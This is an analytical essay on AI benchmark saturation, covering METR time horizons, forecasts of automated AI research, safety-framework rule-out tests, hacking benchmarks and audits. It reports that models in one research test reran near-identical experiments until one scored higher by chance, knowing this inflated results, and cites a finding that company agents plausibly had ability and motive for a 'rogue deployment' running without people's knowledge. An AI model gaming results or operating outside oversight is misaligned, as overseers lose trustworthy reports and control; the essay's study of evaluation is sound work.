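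Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects individual time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, but the analysis did not test for this bias.

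METR's new results, published on 20 November 2026, add much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR is still guarded. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

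The update came about nine months after METR called the previous suite nearly saturated. For the last six of those months, METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable. On this test, at least, models improved faster than the builders could replace the tasks.

METR is also trying a method that doesn't require tasks that models fail. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The method can compare two strong models as long as the script can still be made faster. But the pilot used only one task, and every new comparison requires more hours of skilled human work.

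### Whether replacement can keep up

The company Artificial Analysis ranks models by a weighted average of several tests. For version 5.0 of its index, from October 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine current tests and 14 "legacy" ones, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Another 13 evaluations are in use outside the index, so there is evidently no general shortage of tests.

The original Humanity's Last Exam is one of the 14 legacy tests even though it is not yet saturated. Four of the nine current tests are newer versions or harder selections of legacy tests: HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the hard subset of CritPt v2. Updating a test is presumably cheaper than building a new one, since the builders can reuse the software and often some of the tasks.

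The nine benchmarks on the list also depart from the older format, since none is multiple-choice and models use tools in six of them. Most are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about six points, compared with 0.4 points on a test the size of MMLU. Comparing models task by task and running each task three times both help, but small differences between models will often remain uncertain, which makes small tests prone to stagnation.

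People who doubt that benchmarking can keep up point to both money and time. Burnham answers the concern about money by comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Adamczewski adds that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, and that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable. Both points are persuasive for the industry as a whole, since even a million dollars is tiny next to what the leading companies spend. They are less reassuring for universities and non-profits, which don't automatically get a share of that revenue. If AI companies pay for the tests, outsiders have more reason to worry about the tests' independence.

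Burnham also argues that more capable models leave more to measure. Early language models could do so little that there were few interesting questions to ask about them. Today, any useful task that a model still fails after half a day of serious attempts could be the basis of a benchmark. This is a good reason to expect that unsaturated tests will remain possible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will build them in time.

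To save time, Burnham recommends releasing a few difficult tasks early and expanding the set only if models fail them. Something like this is already happening. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's index, though it is still at version 0.1. Burnham thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on release is useful, because it shows that models can do the tasks.

AI can also speed up benchmark construction. Adamczewski guesses that it doubled the speed of work on MirrorCode, though he is very uncertain. It seems to help mostly with programming. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. If models get better at designing evaluations, benchmark construction could speed up along with AI progress, but for now people still have to supply most of the ideas.

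Timing people on very long tasks is the hardest part to speed up. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold over the six months it might take to build a benchmark and the year after its release. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, a test that was still challenging at the end of that year would need tasks of about 1,280 hours. A single attempt would cost at least $64,000 at METR's minimum rate. A rich company could easily pay that, but the attempt would take one person 32 weeks of full-time work, longer than the six months set aside for building the whole benchmark. Paying for more attempts in parallel wouldn't make any of them finish sooner. Builders would have to guess the human times, use past projects with recorded hours, or give up measuring tasks in human time.

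## What saturation does to forecasts and safety rules

The tasks a model completes set a lower bound on its ability, and the tasks it keeps failing probably set an upper bound. A saturated test gives only the lower bound, because the model fails too few tasks to set an upper one.

If a model fails all 30 tasks on a test, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on similar tasks is below about 10%. If it passes all 30, we can be equally confident that the rate is above about 90%, but the result doesn't show how well it would do on harder tasks.

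Claude Opus 4.6 came close to saturating METR's task suite. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. As Understanding AI pointed out, nobody could then tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Upper bounds on a model's ability were never fully reliable, since a model may fail a test only because its agent program is poor. But forecasters use them to judge how far models still have to go, and AI companies use them to argue that a model is safe to release.

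### Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research without human involvement, which Clark defines as a system that could plausibly build its own successor, would happen by the end of 2028. The forecast rests largely on benchmark scores that rose quickly.

AI systems are software, and models now write software well. The length of task they could complete alone grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, and many everyday jobs in AI research, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours. Models are also improving at more specialised research skills, and one agent can now manage several others, so AI can link these pieces of research work together.

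The evidence on research skills includes MLE-Bench, a set of 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The share of competitions in which a system does well enough for a medal rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months.

In PostTrainBench, an agent trains a small open model to do better on a particular test, such as GSM8K. A test that the leading models saturated long ago can still distinguish between small ones. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions of the same small models trained by their developers' researchers. Clark describes this as about half the human improvement, which would be right if the untrained models scored close to zero. If they started at 10%, for example, the agents achieved only 37% to 44% of the human gain. However, the agents had a fixed time budget, and the human teams presumably had much longer.

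Clark also cites Anthropic's test of how much each new model can speed up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times.

Clark doubts that models can yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that they may not need to. Most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Clark thinks that even fairly uncreative models could do this.

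### What the scores leave out

Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and puts weight on the overall trend instead. Flaws that differ from test to test partly cancel out in that trend, but a flaw that the tests share does not.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench and PostTrainBench among tests that software can grade automatically. Software can't readily grade much of research, such as choosing a hypothesis or deciding to abandon an approach and start again. As Newsroom America notes, companies also find it easier to train models on work that software can check. Benchmarks therefore over-represent the tasks on which models improve fastest.

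The gap is visible in work that people have to grade. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That level of performance is useful, but well below what the same generation of models scores on many standard benchmarks.

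A second problem is that the amount of ability a percentage point represents can vary. If 40 of a test's 100 tasks depend on the same skill, a model that acquires it can gain 40 points at once, while a much larger advance in another skill may add only two.

On MLE-Bench, how much progress remains depends on the scale used. In percentage points, models had covered more than half the distance from 16.9% to 95% by February 2026. In odds, the scale behind the S-shaped curves of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they had improved about ninefold and needed to improve another 10.5-fold to reach 95%. On that scale, the remaining 31 points would take slightly more progress than the previous 47. Neither scale is the correct one, and neither measures how much of AI research a model could do.

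Time horizons have more natural units, but the same question arises. The horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. That gain was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it amounted to about 1.3 doublings, after more than nine since 2022.

Clark's forecast could still be right. Rising scores are good evidence that models are getting better at parts of AI research, but a date like 2028 depends on how much is left, which the scores can't show.

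### Tests of whole research projects

Two groups have tried to test AI models' research ability more directly. Epoch AI chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a method as good, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

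Sol's figure is 35% on a generous reading, which ignores that its method made training much slower. The lower figure corrects for this. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their working notes show they recognised that this would inflate the results.

This task had a numerical score, so the difficulty of grading can't explain the failure. A lack of ideas can't fully explain it, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, did not fully solve the task either. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. This counts against Clark's argument, which assumes that models have largely mastered executing known ideas.

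Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the human authors', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

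Both studies are small: Epoch AI tested one innovation, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two papers. The reviewers in the second study knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A second model reproduced nearly all the failures on one of the papers, so a fault in the agent software is a less likely explanation. The results are strong evidence that models could not reliably do independent research in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

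Some results also support Clark. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder. This resembles the early proof of concept that Clark had expected within a year or two, although later training is only one stage of building a model.

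The most important evidence for Clark came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

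The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that much of the public case uses a version of the ECI. "Twice as fast" therefore means about twice as many index points a month, which is twice the progress only if a point today represents as much ability as a point did in 2024. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

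Faster research directed by people is also different from research done without them. Still, if the doubling is real, progress that would have taken until the end of 2028 could arrive little more than a year after Clark made the forecast. The failures in the two research tests would then soon be out of date.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark results have been both too high and too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

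According to Faisal's account of METR's November results, the latest models can finish tasks about a working week long. If that means a horizon of about 40 hours, the result was near the top of the January range and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a miss in the other direction. There had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Progress was still faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024.

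Saturation makes such forecasts harder to make and to check. From May to November 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could have said whether models had passed the 24 hours in Cotra's forecast.

### Rule-out tests and Claude Opus 4.6

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Each company names a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research unaided, and designs tasks that should be easier than the real thing. If a model fails these tasks, the company concludes that the model lacks the ability and releases it under existing safeguards.

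A pass leaves open whether the model is dangerous, because the tasks only partly capture the real ability. The company can then strengthen its safeguards as a precaution, build harder tests or look for another reason to believe the model is safe. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons.

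Anthropic decided differently in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out the automated tests of AI research, so the company could no longer use them to show that the model was below the next threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and reported that none of them thought the model had reached that level.

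The sixteen researchers were judging their employer's product. Even if they had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, a unanimous "no" from so few people would be compatible with about one in six of the company's researchers believing the opposite.

Anthropic's risk report of that month also used a staff survey. In a review of the report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced researchers. In an updated review, METR (2026) noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

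METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. So the decision was probably right, but the published case for it was inadequate.

The objection about acceleration soon mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather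 than what it had observed. No fixed set of tasks would have established whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold, since it concerns the speed of a whole company's research.

### Hacking tests and the law

Tests of hacking skill had the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outgrown the older benchmarks, which consist of scripted challenges and searches for old bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the team considered these tests "useless".

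Slater sells AI-driven security testing and has an interest in impressive results, and the statement covers only public benchmarks. But a government that wants to know the most damage a model could do learns little from a set of puzzles on which models already score at or near the maximum.

US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and lets officials use realistic targets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are sound or already saturated. In November The Information reported that the government was withholding details of its framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

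The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this class includes models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such abilities. The European Commission can also designate a model based on other criteria, including its benchmark results, size and number of users.

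Here a benchmark is used to show that a model is capable, so a lower bound on its ability is enough. If older and smaller models all score near a test's ceiling because it is saturated, they will seem to match the most advanced ones, and the Commission could put too many models in the risky class. This is the opposite of the error in safety frameworks.

Akhtar and colleagues cite Article 51 in their conference slides and warn that governments often can't update static lists of benchmarks as fast as the tests become outdated. Article 51 contains no such list, and the Commission can add benchmarks without a new law. The warning applies more directly after classification, when companies must evaluate these models for systemic risks. Here again, a saturated test doesn't prove that a danger is absent.

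### What could replace rule-out tests

One alternative is a trial in which some people work with a model and others without it. Such a trial measures the practical effect of AI instead of inferring it from a score, and it has no fixed ceiling. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

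The result applies to one setting and one generation of tools, and this narrowness is the main weakness of trials. Trials take months, and companies may release much stronger models before the results are in. Trials of dangerous abilities also have to use harmless stand-ins, so they don't measure the actual threat directly.

Surveys are much faster and can cover things that are hard to grade, such as research judgment. But programmers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR recommends larger samples and more precise questions, which would reduce the noise but not correct a bias that all respondents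 share.

Outside auditors can combine several kinds of evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of its conclusions, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge. A public benchmark could hardly have established this, because the risk depends on how the companies use and monitor their models.

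Auditors depend on the companies for access, though. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the company had the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Auditing doesn't remove the need for tests that models can fail, but it is the most promising of the three for decisions about a particular model, because an auditor can check a survey against internal data and order new tests.

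Governments could do some of this work themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that traditional rule-making was too slow for AI, and that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials could then notice dangerous abilities early instead of relying on what companies chose to publish.

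Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Six of its researchers co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so government staff are helping to develop new kinds of tests as well as running old ones. The American plan for classified benchmarking also gives the state a direct role in measurement, but the public learns little if the results stay secret. A standing institute can replace tests as they saturate, unlike a rule that lists specific benchmarks, but it faces the same costs and delays as anyone else who builds tests.
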